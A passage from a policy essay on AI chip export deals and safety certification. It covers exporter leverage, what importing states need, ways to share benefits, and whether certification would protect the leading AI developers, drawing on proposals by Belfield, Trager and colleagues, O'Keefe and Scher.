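Tighter controls help the exporter only if it can conclude an agreement within two years. After three years, the importer would refuse the standards with or without tighter controls. That is little time to set up an international inspection system. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

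Another supplier would also make the exporter's threat not to sell less credible. In the earlier example, a sale without standards was worth −0.4 to the exporter. Suppose that, if refused, the importer would buy a rival's chips and cause 0.9 units of harm with them. Selling without standards would then add only 0.5 units of harm, so the sale would be worth +0.5 to the exporter. With well-verified standards on all the importer's models, it would be worth +1.3. The exporter would still gain 0.8 from the standards, but the importer would know that the exporter prefers a sale without them to no sale.

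This is the best argument for offering access while buyers still want it. An early offer might also slow the growth of rival chipmakers by taking some of their customers. But China's import restrictions suggest that a government determined to build its own industry can prevent this. An early offer is useful only if the exporter can verify compliance with the standards, because otherwise the harm from selling access also comes sooner.

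Pressure and offers can work together if the importer knows how to end the pressure. Belfield makes this point about China. Existing controls deny China the best chips whatever safety rules it adopts, while his proposed agreement would offer a way to regain access. The promise of access would have to survive changes of government in Washington, or China would have little reason to act on it. The exporter's leverage may last longer over countries with no chip industry, because they would have to wait until a rival supplier had enough good chips to export.

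### What weaker states would need

A state that depends on imported chips would want to help write the standards. Such a state would have the least influence under the superintelligence ban, because the ban's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, although they could later admit others. Trager and colleagues would put representatives of states with and without leading AI developers on the board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. They also describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. A similar rule for AI would stop the main chip exporters from outvoting everyone else, but those exporters might then refuse to join.

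Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group because a few states could agree sooner, and the prospect of their going ahead alone might push others to compromise. But states outside the group would later have to accept rules written without them or lose access to members' markets. The founders could reduce this disadvantage by agreeing to review the standards once membership reached a certain size.

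The importer would also want a secure supply. None of the four designs sets a minimum quantity of chips that members must sell each other, so an importer could meet every standard and still wait behind richer customers. The NPT's promise of nuclear technology had the same weakness. A contract for a fixed number of chips each year, at a price no higher than other members pay, would be worth more than a general right to buy.

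Compliance costs would most burden states without an AI regulator. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would monitor companies for states that want this, so small countries would not need their own specialists. O'Keefe would let recipients choose between cash and help building their own expertise. He notes that international arms control bodies have often lacked money, and leaves open how members would pay.

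Such help can make up for some uncertainty about access. In the earlier example, uncertain access was worth about 6.2 units to the importer, too little to justify a testing laboratory that cost 10. If the exporter paid 4 units of the cost, the importer would accept. The exporter could instead make its promise more reliable. If the annual chance of losing access fell from one in four to one in ten, access would be worth

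2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5,

and the importer would pay for the whole laboratory itself. A credible promise could thus save the exporter money, provided that it was willing to give up some freedom to change its rules.

Importers would also need protection against revised standards. Standards must be open to revision because new models may have dangers that old tests miss. Under the superintelligence ban, the head of the technical body could lower the training limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. An importer could ask for similar limits in a chip deal. For instance, the exporter might be allowed to suspend new shipments immediately, but have to win an independent panel's approval within a month and keep supplying spare parts in the meantime. Without such limits, an exporter could keep adding conditions once the importer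 had built data centres around its chips.

### Sharing benefits without giving up control

Many poorer states may want to use AI more than they want large numbers of chips. O'Keefe lists possible benefits such as cheaper access to leading models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing power reserved for running them. He thinks recipients should lead in deciding what they receive, and acknowledges that some in the Global South feel earlier programmes, such as the IAEA's, fell short of their promises. An unattractive offer might lose out to Chinese aid with fewer conditions.

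The benefits that are safest for the giver tend to be the least secure for the recipient:

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model online | Yes, at once | The recipient loses a service it depends on |
| Reserved computing power abroad | Yes, at once | The same |
| Chips | New shipments only | The recipient leaves and keeps the chips |
| A copy of the trained model | No | The recipient removes its safeguards or passes it on |
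| Cash and training for staff | Future payments only | The recipient spends the money on something else |

O'Keefe recognises this conflict and calls for benefits that help recipients but would not reward them for leaving. Online access does the most to prevent misuse, but it leaves a country's schools or hospitals dependent on a foreign company. Several suppliers could reduce that dependence if they all agreed to keep essential services running during a dispute. Money and training add little to the danger from AI, so offering them in exchange for safety standards is better than offering chips. The forest simulation also supported using cash, because cash compensated the weaker side without distorting trade.

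Governments have considered some programmes of this kind. Belfield reports that before the AI summit in France in early 2025, its organiser Anne Bouverot called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. At 2025 prices, the whole fund would have bought fewer than 20,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The United States reportedly approved far more H200s than that for a single Chinese buyer. A fund of this size could support many testing laboratories or research projects, but it could not give every developing country the means to train a leading model.

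Trager and colleagues would make either their proposed certification body or a separate organisation responsible for sharing safe technology. With a separate organisation, a dispute over a failed inspection need not interrupt medical or educational services. But states would have less incentive to comply, because they could lose their certificates and keep the benefits. The members would have to decide which benefits to make conditional on meeting the safety standards and which to provide anyway.

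### Whether certification would protect the leaders

Critics of licensing and certification fear that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Compliance takes up a smaller share of a large developer's budget. Required tests that cost $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $10 million one. Countries whose first developers are small face the same problem.

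The usual way to avoid burdening new developers is to exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. Belfield expects such a threshold to affect only a few very large companies, for which the tests would be a small part of the total cost. But more efficient algorithms make the threshold harder to maintain. If models below it become dangerous, governments will have to either lower it and burden new developers, or keep it and leave some dangerous models untested.

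A ban on imports from uncertified states could also protect members' companies from foreign competition. For example, a firm in an uncertified country that sells a harmless translation program containing AI might lose its customers in member states because its government has no certified regulator, however carefully the firm tests the program. That pressure makes certifying whole countries effective, but it falls on companies that may have no influence over their government. Letting individual firms prove their safety would be fairer to them but would weaken the government's incentive to act.

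The superintelligence ban would protect existing leaders most directly. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could keep running them, but a newcomer could not use as much computing power to train a comparable model from scratch. The ban would also limit further training of the old models, so the leaders could not move much further ahead. Still, a country with no leading model when the ban began would have to rent or copy someone else's until the ban ended, which could take decades.

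Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern" and propose board seats for outside experts and civil society. Two of their paper's twelve authors were Microsoft employees, and O'Keefe discloses that he used to work at OpenAI. These connections do not show that either plan favours those companies, but they give importers a reason to insist that exporters' own developers face the same tests, inspectors and penalties. If an exporter refused, it would be hard to tell whether its standards were meant to prevent harm or to protect its lead.
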